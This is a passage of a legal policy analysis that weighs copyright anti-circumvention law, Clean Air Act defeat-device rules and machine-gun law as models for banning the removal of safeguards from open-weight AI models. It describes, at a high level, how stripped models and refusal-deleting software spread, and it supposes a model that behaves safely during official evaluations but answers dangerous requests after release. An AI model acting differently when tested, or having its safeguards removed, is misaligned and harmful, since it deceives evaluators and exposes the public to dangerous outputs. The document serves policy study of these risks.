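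Under penalties like these, a company that sold access to models stripped of their safeguards could face prosecution, but a hobbyist who gave them away would usually face only a civil suit. A film studio has reason to sue because it loses sales when people copy its films, but the developer of a free open-weight model has little reason to, since it loses little when a stranger strips a copy. An AI law modeled on section 1201 would therefore probably need a public authority to enforce it.

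The statute has several permanent exceptions. Non-profit libraries and schools may break a lock to decide whether to buy a work, and police and intelligence agencies may do so in authorised investigations. Programmers may do so to make their own software work with another program. People may also disable a control that secretly collects personal information about what they do online. Encryption researchers may break a lock only if they obtained the work lawfully and first tried to get permission, and a court will also consider their training and whether they told the copyright owner what they found. Security testers may do so only with the authorisation of the computer's owner or operator.

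Some of these exceptions also cover tools. An encryption researcher may write a program to break a lock and give it to a collaborator, and programmers and security testers have comparable rights. The exception for libraries lets a library break a lock to inspect a work, but it doesn't give anyone the right to sell the library a program for doing so.

### Exemptions every three years

Congress expected the ban on breaking access controls to sometimes block lawful uses it had not foreseen. So every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which kinds of works to exempt. People first petition the Copyright Office, which groups the proposals into classes and invites evidence for and against each class. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, and makes a recommendation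 to the Librarian.

The petitioners must show that the ban is harming, or is likely to harm in the next three years, people's ability to make non-infringing uses of a class of works. The Register recommends an exemption only if "the preponderance of the evidence" supports it, as the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) restated in its most recent final rule. The Librarian must also consider factors such as how the ban affects teaching, criticism and research, and how circumvention affects the market for the works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists current exemptions for people who take film excerpts for documentaries, non-commercial videos and university teaching.

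An exemption lapses after three years unless somebody asks to renew it. The U.S. Copyright Office has made renewal easier with a shortened procedure. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office had reviewed 43 renewal petitions by October 2026, and the Register of Copyrights intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, which had met opposition. The Office grouped that exemption and the new proposals into ten classes for public comment, which runs until March 2027. Renewed exemptions will apply from October 2027 to October 2030.

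This procedure lets the law adapt without an act of Congress, but it is slow compared with AI development. A security researcher who needed an exemption just after one cycle closed would wait about three years for the next, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

The exemptions also permit less than they seem to. Under the statute, an exemption is no defence in an action to enforce any other provision, including the two bans on tools. A film lecturer with an exemption may break the lock on a disc to show her students a clip, but nobody may sell or give her a program that does it. She might even be breaking the law by writing one herself, because the ban covers people who "manufacture" tools. The restriction presumably exists because a program supplied to lecturers would work just as well for pirates. But it makes an exemption most useful to people who can break the lock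 without help or are willing to use an illegally supplied program. Under an AI law with the same structure, a security tester could have permission to remove a model's safeguards but no lawful source of the software for doing it.

### The DVD case

Film studios began releasing films on DVD in 1997, encrypted with the Content Scramble System (CSS). CSS scrambled the film so that a player could restore it only with secret keys, which the studios licensed to manufacturers. Manufacturers had to keep the keys confidential and prevent their players from passing the data to a recording device, so a viewer with a licensed player could watch a film but not copy the file.

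In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online took apart a licensed DVD player for Windows and extracted its decryption keys. Johansen then wrote a program called DeCSS, which decrypted a disc and saved the film on the user's hard drive as an ordinary file, with virtually no loss of quality. The evidence suggested that he wanted to build a player for Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. But anyone with the file could also compress it and send it over the internet.

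By the end of 1999, hundreds of websites were posting DeCSS. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, and some sites refused. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program on his site, 2600.com, at the end of an article about how CSS had been cracked. Eight studios sued him in January 2000 under the ban on tools. Judge Lewis Kaplan's trial decision, *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, is named after another defendant.

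Corley argued that CSS did not "effectively" control access because a teenager had easily broken it. The judge rejected this argument as spurious, since a lock does not have to be strong to count under the statute. Otherwise, the law would protect only the locks that least needed it. The judge also held that the plan to build a Linux player was irrelevant, and that Corley was liable even if some people needed DeCSS for fair uses. After an early court order, Corley had taken down the program but kept linking to other sites that offered it, which he called "electronic civil disobedience". The judge held that providing these links was also trafficking.

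The Second Circuit upheld the decision in November 2001. Corley pointed to a clause preserving fair use, but the court held that the clause preserves fair use as a defence to copyright infringement and does not permit anyone to break a lock. He also argued that people who buy a DVD have the copyright owner's authority to watch it. The court replied that this authority does not extend to decrypting the film. It also rejected his free-speech arguments.

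The studios won the case but did not get DeCSS off the internet. Within months of its release it was widely available in many versions, and it still was when the appeal court ruled. Judge Kaplan had recognised this and justified his order partly as a warning to others. Norway prosecuted Johansen, but its courts acquitted him in 2003. Programs that decrypt DVDs are still easy to find. The ban worked better against businesses. 321 Studios, which openly sold DVD-copying software, lost in court in 2004 and closed that year.

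There is little direct evidence of how section 1201 has affected copying. Judge Kaplan had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had helped pirates, and relied on the threat of piracy and the cost to the studios of developing new protections. Later changes in the amount of copying are hard to attribute to the statute, because over the same period internet connections became faster, streaming services appeared and copyright owners brought many ordinary infringement suits. The law may have encouraged the studios to release more films digitally, since they were reluctant to do so without protection, but DVDs were already on sale a year before Congress passed it.

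The law probably did more to control what shops sold than to keep pirated films off the internet. A pirate site needs only one decrypted copy of a film, which one person beyond the law's reach can supply. Stripped models spread in the same way. A DVD player manufacturer can be found and sued, so it has to accept the studios' conditions before selling a player that decrypts DVDs. The DVD experience therefore gives little hope that a ban on stripping would make stripped models scarce, but somewhat more hope that a ban on supply would keep them out of ordinary commercial services.

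### Does section 1201 already cover safeguard removal?

Section 1201 almost certainly does not forbid removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. It protects only locks on copyrighted works, and a model's weights probably aren't copyrighted. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights lack a human author. The Copyright Office said in 2023 that a person who merely prompts an AI system is not the author of its output, because the machine determines how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, because developers choose the data and the methods but an automated process sets each of the billions of numbers. Weights are also arguably procedures or methods of operation, which copyright excludes however they are written down.

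One objection is that a compiled program is also a string of numbers that hardly anyone can read, yet copying it is infringement. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiled program is translated from code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not translated from human-written text in the same way. A developer might instead claim copyright in its collection of training data, but American law has no separate right in databases, and developers mostly gather other people's material by automated means. The software that runs a model is probably under copyright, but users can run the weights with different software.

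Henderson and Lemley are predicting what courts will do, and a court could disagree. A developer that wrote much of its training material by hand would have a better claim to authorship than one that filtered data from the web. But Henderson and Lemley point out that the training process determines the values of the weights even when the dataset was assembled to give a model particular opinions.

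A more inventive claim would rely on the copyrighted text that models sometimes memorise. A chatbot asked to read out *Harry Potter* will refuse, and its developer could describe the refusal as a lock on the book. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone will try this, because developers are fighting lawsuits in which they deny that their models store copyrighted works. The claim is also weak because the statute requires the lock to operate with the authority of the copyright owner, who is J. K. Rowling or her publisher, not the AI developer.

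Even if weights were under copyright, safety training would not control access to them. A person who has downloaded an open-weight model already has all of it, and safety training affects only how the model answers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reached a similar conclusion when the Register recommended refusing an exemption for AI research. It reasoned that separate filters, hidden instructions added to a user's prompt, and safety training do not require a user to apply any information or process to get an answer, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through in ordinary use.

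The Office also briefly considered fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety training. It wrote that a claim under section 1201 "would encounter several challenges", partly because research had shown that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident. Safety training is hard to describe as a lock if people regularly weaken it without noticing.

The DVD lock still counted as effective after a teenager had broken it, but it differs from safety training in how it works as well as in strength. Every licensed DVD player had to use a key to show any film, so CSS controlled access to the film even though somebody had stolen the keys. Nobody needs a key to question a model that has had safety training. The model answers most questions and refuses some, and whether it refuses a given question is a matter of probability. In one test that the Office cites, a set of filters blocked 97%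 to 99% of harmful requests and also 2% to 5% of helpful ones.

The Office's opinion does not bind the courts, and the evidence before it mostly concerned clever prompts sent to closed services. NTIA disagreed with part of the opinion, arguing that a researcher who tricks a model into revealing its hidden instructions has circumvented a control. Editing a model's weights to stop it from refusing also fits the words "remove" or "deactivate" much better than clever prompting does. Courts have sometimes taken a broad view of what counts as an access control. Authors Alliance describes a ruling against Yout, a service for downloading audio from YouTube, in which a district court found that altering part of a web address bypassed YouTube's controls. That ruling was still on appeal in November 2025.

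Even under a broad reading of "access", the problem of whether copyright protects the weights would remain. Treating safety training as a copy control would not help either, because a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent does not protect any right of a copyright owner, and the statute does not ban individuals from breaking copy controls.

The licence matters as well, because circumvention means acting without the copyright owner's authority. A developer that publishes a model under a licence allowing anyone to modify it has arguably authorised changes to the safety training too. Corley's argument about authority failed because permission to watch a DVD does not imply permission to decrypt it, but permission to modify a model's weights covers what a person does to remove its refusals. A developer could avoid this problem by using a licence that forbids removing safeguards. The law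 would then protect safeguards only when developers chose restrictive licences, although a stripped model is equally dangerous under either kind of licence.

The three-part test for tools would transfer to AI more easily than the rest of section 1201. Ordinary fine-tuning software has many uses, and its makers do not usually sell it as a way to stop models from refusing. A program that only finds and deletes refusals would probably count as "primarily designed" for that purpose. A legislature could adopt the test without requiring that a copyrighted work be involved.

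### Can developers enforce their licences instead?

Developers often rely on licences that forbid harmful uses. Meta, for example, told the American government that the acceptable use policy for its Llama 2 models "prohibits specific high risk use cases". In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce such terms, even where misuse was clear.

In 2023, Meta tried to stop the spread of its original Llama model by sending copyright takedown notices to people who hosted unofficial copies. It gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. Takedown notices rely on a different part of the DMCA from section 1201, but the sender must still claim copyright in the file. Doubt about whether model weights can be copyrighted therefore weakens these notices as well as claims under section 1201.

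A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a claim for breach may not reach someone who downloads a model stripped of its safeguards from a third party's page and has never dealt with the original developer. Open-source licences usually avoid this problem through copyright. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them infringes copyright, with or without a contract. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, the developer can't enforce a licence this way.

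Federal copyright law may also override contract claims under state law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California refused to let X use its terms of service to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts that X did not own. The judge held that X was trying to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted. Henderson and Lemley think that courts are most likely to apply this reasoning to terms that forbid users to build competing models. Terms against harmful uses are more likely to survive, because they protect the public and do not simply control copying, but copyright law could override them too. Developers may also hesitate to enforce their terms in court. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms prohibited it, and a ruling that upheld one developer's terms could help those websites sue all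 of them.

The federal law against computer hacking is no easier to use. Henderson and Lemley consider a person who downloads an image model, removes its filter for sexual content and makes intimate pictures of someone without consent. Since the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a person must get into something they had no right to enter. Changing a file that is lawfully on one's own computer does not seem to qualify, whatever the purpose.

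These weaknesses also affect the licence revocations that California's AI Transparency Act requires. If the weights are not under copyright, revoking a licence may achieve little by itself, and the scheme depends mostly on the Act's separate order to stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should pass statutes that restrict bad uses of AI directly, rather than count on licence terms. Such statutes would avoid most of the difficulties with copyright and contract, but would still leave people free to remove safeguards and publish the result.

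## How does clean-air law ban emissions defeat devices?

Section 1201 fits AI models poorly because it protects a digital lock only when there is a copyrighted work behind it. American clean-air law protects a vehicle's emissions controls because a regulator requires them to limit exhaust, which harms people who never bought the vehicle. This is much closer to the reason for protecting AI safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the law, has also estimated how many people defeat the controls, so there is more evidence for judging clean-air law than copyright law.

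### What the Clean Air Act forbids

A modern diesel pickup has filters and catalysts in its exhaust, and software that manages them. A diagnostic system monitors this equipment and turns on the "check engine" light when something fails. According to the EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), some owners remove these emissions controls to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, and others do so to get more power or better fuel economy. Removing the hardware is rarely enough, because the truck's software would detect that it was missing. Sellers therefore supply a "delete tune", a file that reprograms the truck to run without its emissions controls and without turning on the warning light.

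Section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, contains two bans. The first forbids anyone to "remove or render inoperative" a device or design feature that the manufacturer installed to comply with emissions rules. After the vehicle reaches its buyer, this ban applies only to people who act knowingly. The second forbids making, selling, offering for sale or installing a part if "a principal effect" of the part is to "bypass, defeat, or render inoperative" such a device or feature. It applies to anyone who "knows or should know" that someone is offering or installing the part for that use.

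Congress extended these bans in stages. In 1970 it banned manufacturers and dealers from disabling the emissions controls on vehicles they had already sold, and in 1977 it added repair shops and companies that operate fleets. In 1990 it extended the ban to "any person" and added the rule on parts. Until then, federal law restricted businesses but not private owners. A legislature could likewise start by banning only businesses from removing safeguards from AI models.

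The Clean Air Act's rule on parts favours the government more than copyright law's rule on tools does. One of the tests in section 1201 depends on what a tool's maker primarily designed it to do, whereas the Clean Air Act's test depends on what the part does. Disabling emissions controls need only be "a principal effect" of the part, not the only one, so the seller of a tune that adds horsepower and disables a filter gains nothing by pointing to the horsepower. The Act also covers people who "should know" how a part is being used, so a seller whose customers are mainly commuters cannot safely rely on a "for off-road use only" label. A legislature could write a similar test for software that removes safeguards from models, provided it first said which features of a model the law protects.

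The Act lets people remove an emissions control to repair it, or to reach something else that needs repair, as long as the control works properly afterwards. It also allows some conversions to cleaner fuels. The EPA may exempt new vehicles for research, training or national security, but researchers need the agency's permission.

Federal law does not forbid owning or driving an altered truck, but many states forbid driving or selling one. The EPA pursues the manufacturers and suppliers of defeat devices and relies on the states to reduce demand. States can enforce their bans partly because trucks use public roads, where inspectors can examine them. Inspectors have no comparable chance to examine an AI model on a private computer.

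A manufacturer or dealer that disables a vehicle's emissions controls faces a fine of up to $59,114 per vehicle, and anybody else who does so faces up to $5,911. A person who makes, sells or installs defeat devices faces up to $5,911 per part. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* originally set these maximums at $25,000 and $2,500, and the eCFR's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (2026) lists the current amounts, which date from January 2025. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep them because a government shutdown had interrupted the collection of inflation data.

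Because the maximum fine is set per part, a large seller can face an enormous total, but a court must also consider how serious the violation was, how much the seller gained and whether the fine would put it out of business.

### Certification and the Volkswagen fraud

A manufacturer may not sell a new vehicle in the United States without a "certificate of conformity", which the EPA issues after tests show that the design meets its emissions standards. The certificate makes the ban on tampering much easier to apply, because the government needs to show only that a control belonged to the certified design and that the defendant disabled it. It does not have to prove that emissions from a particular vehicle harmed anyone.

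Certification also gives investigators a baseline. They can run an altered truck on rollers, collect its exhaust and compare it with the exhaust of an unaltered truck of the same type. The EPA found that pickups with all their emissions controls removed emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and 15 to 40 times as much particulate matter, or soot.

No regulator issued a comparable certificate for GLM-5.3. Anthropic scored the model before and after its safeguards were removed, which shows that testers can measure the change, but the scores depend on which questions they choose. A refusal rate is also a less direct measure of danger than grams of soot per mile. Without an agreed baseline, a court would have to decide in every case what the safeguard was and whether it had worked. The evaluations proposed in the federal bills of December 2026 could supply that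 baseline if evaluators recorded how each model answered a fixed set of requests before its release.

A baseline is reliable only if the manufacturer is honest. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official test and to run their emissions controls fully only during the test. About half a million of the cars were in the United States, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution*. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and another $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*.

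Volkswagen obtained its certificates by deceit, and its customers had altered nothing. The government could pursue one rich defendant that had designed every car. With pickups, the manufacturer has usually complied, and the government faces many owners and sellers. An AI developer whose model refused dangerous requests during an official evaluation but answered them after release would resemble Volkswagen, and a ban on removing safeguards would not cover that developer.

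### Cars converted for racing

The exceptions in section 203(a)(3) do not mention racing. The Act defines a motor vehicle as a vehicle designed to carry people or property on a street or highway, so a car built from the start for the track falls outside the definition. The dispute is about road cars that their owners convert for racing and never drive on the road again.

The EPA has held that a car certified for the road remains a motor vehicle whatever its owner later does with it, so disabling its emissions controls is illegal. The Specialty Equipment Market Association, which represents makers of aftermarket parts, replies that Congress never meant to regulate race cars. Amateur racing depends heavily on converted road cars, and racers had been converting them for decades. In 2015 the EPA put its position into a draft rule that mainly concerned greenhouse gases from trucks. After protests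 it removed the wording in 2016, but it did not change its interpretation. It said it was mainly concerned with vehicles used on public roads and the companies selling defeat devices for them. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a Recognizing the Protection of Motorsports Act to make conversions lawful for cars used only in competition, but none of these bills had passed by the end of 2024.

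The racers have a good case on pollution, since a car trailered to the track and driven a few weekends a year adds very little. The problem is that a tune sold for racing works just as well on public roads, and the seller rarely sees where the buyer drives. The EPA found sales of parts for removing emissions controls in all 50 states and about 83% of counties, which suggests a market far larger than motor sport.

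An exemption for anyone who sells parts "for racing" would give almost every seller a defence. An exemption only for racers would let them alter their cars but leave them with nobody to buy the parts from, like the film lecturer under section 1201. One solution would be to let sellers supply only customers who can prove they race, for instance with a competition licence. An exemption for security testers in an AI law would need a similar check, since anybody can tell a company like Abliteration that they are testing their own network.

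### Half a million trucks and 189 cases

In November 2020 the EPA estimated that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about ten years. Its staff counted sales of delete tunes, the software used to disable those controls, in records that investigators had collected from companies suspected of selling defeat devices. They treated each tune as one truck because a customer usually has to enter a vehicle's identification number to unlock the software.

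The EPA confirmed 352,109 trucks this way. For some products it had records only from distributors, which might have handled only part of the sales. Its staff assumed that those records covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the total, depending on how many other distributors offered the product, and scaled the numbers up. For example, if they judged that 300 recorded sales were 75% of the total, they counted 400. The final estimate was 557,478 trucks, or about 15% of pickups in that weight class that had originally come with the controls.

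The staff multiplied the number of trucks by the miles each would probably still travel and by the extra pollution per mile. They estimated that the trucks would emit about 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides and about 5,400 tons of excess soot over their remaining lives. It would take more than nine million additional unaltered pickups to emit that much nitrogen oxides.

The scaled-up figure depends on the staff's rough assumptions, and some buyers may never have installed their tunes or may have restored their trucks later. But the EPA also had no sales data for 12 product lines it knew about, and it left out other classes of vehicle and trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware. The agency avoided calling the result a national estimate. The confirmed figure is already large and is safer to cite.

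The EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. According to the EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, it completed 172 civil cases, with $55.5 million in penalties, and 17 criminal cases, with $5.6 million in penalties and a combined 54 months of incarceration. These 189 cases amount to about one for every 2,950 trucks in the estimate. The comparison is rough because people altered those trucks between 2009 and 2019, before most of this enforcement.

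The EPA mostly pursued manufacturers, sellers and busy repair shops. By November 2020 it had resolved more than 70 civil cases in a few years, covering more than a million defeat devices of all types, or roughly 14,000 per case. The same number of cases against individual truck owners would have achieved very little. When the EPA (2020) settled with three companies in Washington State and Idaho that March, it linked their products to at least 49 million pounds of excess emissions. The agency's estimate itself depended on cases like these, because it learned about the trucks from sellers' records.

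Stopping a seller prevents later sales but does not restore the emissions controls on altered trucks already on the road. The EPA's results count the cases it finished and do not measure whether fewer people altered their trucks afterwards. The agency had no national tampering rate from before its enforcement campaign to compare with a later one, so the campaign's effect on pollution is unknown.

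The fines were often small for the size of the business. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) describes how the government linked Aaron Rudolf of North Carolina to more than 250,000 defeat devices. He and his company faced $10 million in civil penalties and criminal fines, or about $40 per device. At the current maximum of $5,911 per part, the penalty for that many devices could reach almost $1.5 billion. Another North Carolina seller, Matt Geouge, kept selling after the EPA warned him in 2015 and received a one-year prison sentence for selling more than 14,000 devices.

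A company that sells delete tunes has to supply a new one for each truck, so closing the company cuts off its supply. Closing one uploader's page would do much less to limit access to a model stripped of its safeguards, because copies would keep circulating. An inference provider is more like the tune seller, because its customers lose access when it stops running the model.

### Are online marketplaces responsible?

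In 2023 the Justice Department tried to hold an online marketplace liable by suing eBay, alleging that it had sold, offered or caused the sale of more than 343,000 defeat devices. Independent sellers had listed the devices, but the Act also forbids "causing" a prohibited sale, and the government argued that eBay controlled nearly every step of the transaction.

In 2024, Judge Orelia Merchant of the Eastern District of New York dismissed *United States v. eBay Inc*. According to Goldman's *eBay Isn’t Liable for Merchants’ Sales of Items That Violate Environmental Laws*, she reasoned that a company sells an item only if it possesses or owns it, and eBay did neither. She also found that promoting products in search results and sending coupons to shoppers did not amount to causing the sales.

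The judge also held that eBay was immune under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most civil liability for information that other people provide. A service loses this protection if it materially contributes to what makes the information unlawful. The judge considered eBay's automatic messages and payment software neutral tools that made no such contribution. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in April 2025 through the Justice Department's *Unopposed Motion for Voluntary Dismissal* (2025), so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

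Four months later, the Second Circuit did rule on similar questions, in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). EZ Lynk sells a device that plugs into a vehicle, along with an app through which customers can obtain tunes written by other companies. According to the law firm Sidley, the trial judge accepted that the whole system could be a defeat device, but not that the plug-in part alone could be. The judge nonetheless dismissed the case because of Section 230. The Second Circuit revived it, finding that the government had adequately alleged that EZ Lynk "directly and materially contributed to" the creation of delete tunes. The government still had to prove its claims.

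A model host falls between the two companies. It stores the files and delivers them to users, so it "has" a stripped model in a way that eBay never had a tuner. But if a stranger made and uploaded the model, the host could claim immunity because it was passing on someone else's information. An inference provider that strips a model itself could hardly make that claim.

Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law that denies Section 230 immunity to hosts that knowingly supply stripped models. States cannot do this because the federal immunity overrides conflicting state law, which could become a problem for AB 853, California's labelling rule for hosts. Goldman also points out that Section 230 never blocks federal criminal cases, so it would not have stopped prosecutors from charging eBay.

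### Pardons and the retreat from criminal cases

Criminal cases have since become the weakest part of the enforcement system. Section 203 carries only civil penalties, so prosecutors relied on another part of the Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly tamper with a monitoring device that the law requires people to maintain. They argued that a truck's diagnostic system was such a device and that a delete tune tampered with it.

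In July 2025 Tracy Coiteux, a body-shop owner appealing her conviction, argued that the Clean Air Act does not require anyone to maintain a vehicle's diagnostic system, so tampering with it could only be a civil violation. EPA lawyers disagreed, writing in an internal memo seen by CBS News that Congress wanted vehicles to meet emissions standards in everyday use as well as when new. But in January 2026, before the appeal court had ruled, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche adopted the defence argument and told prosecutors to drop their pending cases. CBS News reported that the order could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and more than 20 investigations.

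The Justice Department publicly described the change as a use of its discretion, meant partly to avoid "overcriminalization", according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). The change also affected people who had already pleaded guilty. In March 2026 a court ended the probation of Rudolf's company, Rudy's Performance Parts, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. Sidley (2026), which represented the company, said the government had not opposed the request.

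In November 2025, President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison. On 3 July 2026 he pardoned nine more people, including Rudolf and Geouge. Their offences ranged from altering about a dozen trucks to supplying hundreds of thousands of devices. Trump described their actions as "fixing their car" and blamed the Biden administration for the convictions, although the EPA had begun its enforcement drive during his first term. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) reports that the retreat from enforcement alarmed public health advocates, while people in the industry said that truckers and parts makers had needed clearer and more workable rules.

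Many of the convicted mechanics said they had been helping people who could not afford to repair their emissions controls. That was probably true of some customers, and farmers make a related complaint about tractors they cannot repair themselves. But the EPA's figures suggest that being unable to afford repairs was not the usual reason, since owners altered about half the trucks within three years of manufacture, when expensive repairs should have been less common.

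The civil ban survived these changes. In May 2026 the Justice Department was still pursuing EZ Lynk, and AppleWorld.Today (2026) reported that the department had subpoenaed Apple, Amazon and Google for the names, addresses and purchase histories of more than 100,000 users. A case against one supplier can therefore intrude on the privacy of many customers, some of whom may have used the product lawfully. Investigators trying to identify an inference provider's customers could demand similar records, perhaps including what people had asked the model.

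If a legislature wants criminal penalties for supplying models with their safeguards removed, it should write them into the ban so that prosecutors don't have to rely on a clause written for another purpose. Even that would not have protected the convictions that Trump pardoned. Truck owners wanted what the mechanics sold and had sympathetic politicians, while the people breathing the exhaust were scattered and mostly unaware of it. Users tired of pointless refusals could give similar political support to the companies that remove them, and a ban that only the federal government could enforce might then go unenforced without Congress repealing it.

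## How does gun law treat parts and changes that make a weapon more dangerous?

Federal gun law forbids nearly everyone to possess a machine gun, no matter who converted it. It also counts a part made for the conversion as a machine gun, even if the owner has no gun to put it in. Federal clean-air law, by contrast, does not prohibit owning a truck whose emissions controls are gone. An AI rule modeled on the machine-gun ban would make it a crime to keep a model stripped of its safeguards on a laptop, or even to keep the software that removes them.

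### A part that counts as a machine gun

A semi-automatic pistol fires one shot each time the shooter pulls the trigger. A conversion device lets it keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger down. The best-known type, usually called a switch, fits Glock pistols and interferes with the trigger mechanism. It is about the size of a thumbnail, and a person can install one in minutes.

The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". According to the gun-control group Everytown, Congress extended the definition to parts in 1968. The definition in the U.S. Code now covers any single part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for turning a weapon into a machine gun, and any "combination of parts designed and intended" for that use. Under this wording, the federal Bureau of Alcohol,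 Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives ruled that the drop-in auto sear, a small mechanism that makes an AR-15 rifle fire automatically, was itself a machine gun, but exempted sears made before November 1981.

At that time a civilian could still own a new machine gun by registering it and paying a tax. In 1986 Congress banned civilians from possessing machine guns, except those lawfully owned before 19 May of that year, and hardly any switches are old enough to qualify. Illegal possession is punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Someone who carries a converted gun while dealing drugs or committing a violent crime faces at least 30 years, which the judge must add to any other sentence.

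Since the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Staples v. United States*, prosecutors in machine gun possession cases have had to show that the defendant knew about the features that made the weapon a machine gun. They do not have to show that the defendant converted the weapon or meant any harm. A ban on possessing AI models stripped of their safeguards would need a similar knowledge requirement, because a person can easily download such a model without knowing that somebody has altered it.

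The definition also covers weapons "designed to shoot" automatically. In *United States v. Thomas Kuzma*, Judge Collins held for a federal appeals panel that this phrase refers to a weapon's "objective structural features", not the designer's intent, and rejected the argument that it was too vague to enforce. An examiner can check a gun for the holes and cuts that automatic fire requires. An examiner could also compare the weights of an AI model stripped of its safeguards with the original weights to see that someone had changed them, but would have to test the model's behavior to learn what the change did.

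"Solely and exclusively" is a narrower test than copyright law's "primarily designed" or clean-air law's "a principal effect". A gun part with any genuine second use could fall outside the federal definition. That rarely helps someone who sells switches, because a switch's only use is to make a gun fire automatically. But software that finds and deletes a model's refusals has a second use, since researchers use it to study how refusals work and how easily they fail. A legislature that copied the wording for single gun parts might exempt the programs it meant to ban.

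### Guns without serial numbers

Gun law also protects the serial number, which lets investigators trace a gun to its first buyer. Filing it off makes the gun's user harder to catch, though it doesn't make the gun deadlier. Federal law forbids people to possess a gun they know has a missing or altered serial number, if the gun has ever crossed a state or national border. The maximum sentence is five years.

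This provision covers shipping, receiving or possessing a gun whose serial number has been filed off, but not the filing itself. A separate provision on removal applies only to machine guns, silencers and other weapons that owners must register. The gap matters little in practice, because a person who files off a serial number nearly always possesses the gun when they finish. California similarly makes it a misdemeanour to buy, sell or possess a gun while knowing that its identifying marks are gone, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026), an analysis of a bill on 3D printers.

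The federal rule on removed serial numbers applies only to guns that had a manufacturer's number to begin with. Licensed manufacturers must put one on every gun, but people who make guns at home for their own use generally don't have to under federal law. Homemade guns therefore became a way around the rule, much as releasing a model with no safeguards would get around a ban on removing them.

### Bump stocks and a definition that failed

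A bump stock replaces the shoulder stock of a semi-automatic rifle. Welty (2024) explains in *Supreme Court* that it uses the recoil of each shot to bounce the gun back against the shooter's stationary trigger finger. The shooter pushes the rifle forward with the other hand, and it fires repeatedly, almost as fast as a machine gun.

For years ATF told manufacturers that most bump stocks were legal. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used them in the deadliest mass shooting in American history. The next year ATF issued a rule that classed bump stocks as machine guns, so owners had to destroy them or hand them in. Michael Cargill, a gun-shop owner in Texas, handed in two and sued.

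Cargill won by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, explained that the trigger of a semi-automatic rifle has to release the hammer and then reset before it can fire again. A bump stock does not change this, so each function of the trigger still fires one shot, and the device only shortens the time between shots. The Trace (2024) quotes his comparison with a person who has a "lightning-fast trigger finger". Thomas added that the rifle did not fire "automatically" either, because the shooter had to keep pushing it forward.

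Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent focused on the shooter, who pulls the trigger once and then only has to maintain forward pressure, much as a person firing an ordinary machine gun has to keep the trigger back. Her reading fits the law's purpose better, since Congress wanted to restrict weapons that let one person fire many bullets with little effort. But Congress had defined those weapons by their mechanism, and bump stock makers had found a different mechanism with a similar result. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that Congress could amend the law.

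An AI statute that covered only one method of removing safeguards would have the same weakness. If it banned only changes to a model's weights, someone could leave the weights unchanged and distribute a small add-on file that alters the model's behaviour when the two are run together.

### Gun kits and a definition that held

A gun kit contains most or all of the parts of a gun but leaves some work to the buyer, such as drilling holes in the frame. Many sellers argued that a kit was not yet a firearm, so they sold it without a serial number or a background check. The U.S. Supreme Court cited law enforcement reports that about 1,600 untraceable "ghost guns" were used in crimes in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

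The Gun Control Act of 1968, quoted by the Independent Institute, defines a firearm as any weapon that will fire, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted to" fire. It also covers "the frame or receiver of any such weapon", the part that houses the firing mechanism. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that interpreted these words to include some kits and some unfinished frames and receivers. Manufacturers sued before ATF could enforce the rule and won in a trial court and an appeals court, but the Supreme Court reversed those decisions by seven votes to two (SCOTUSblog, *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025).

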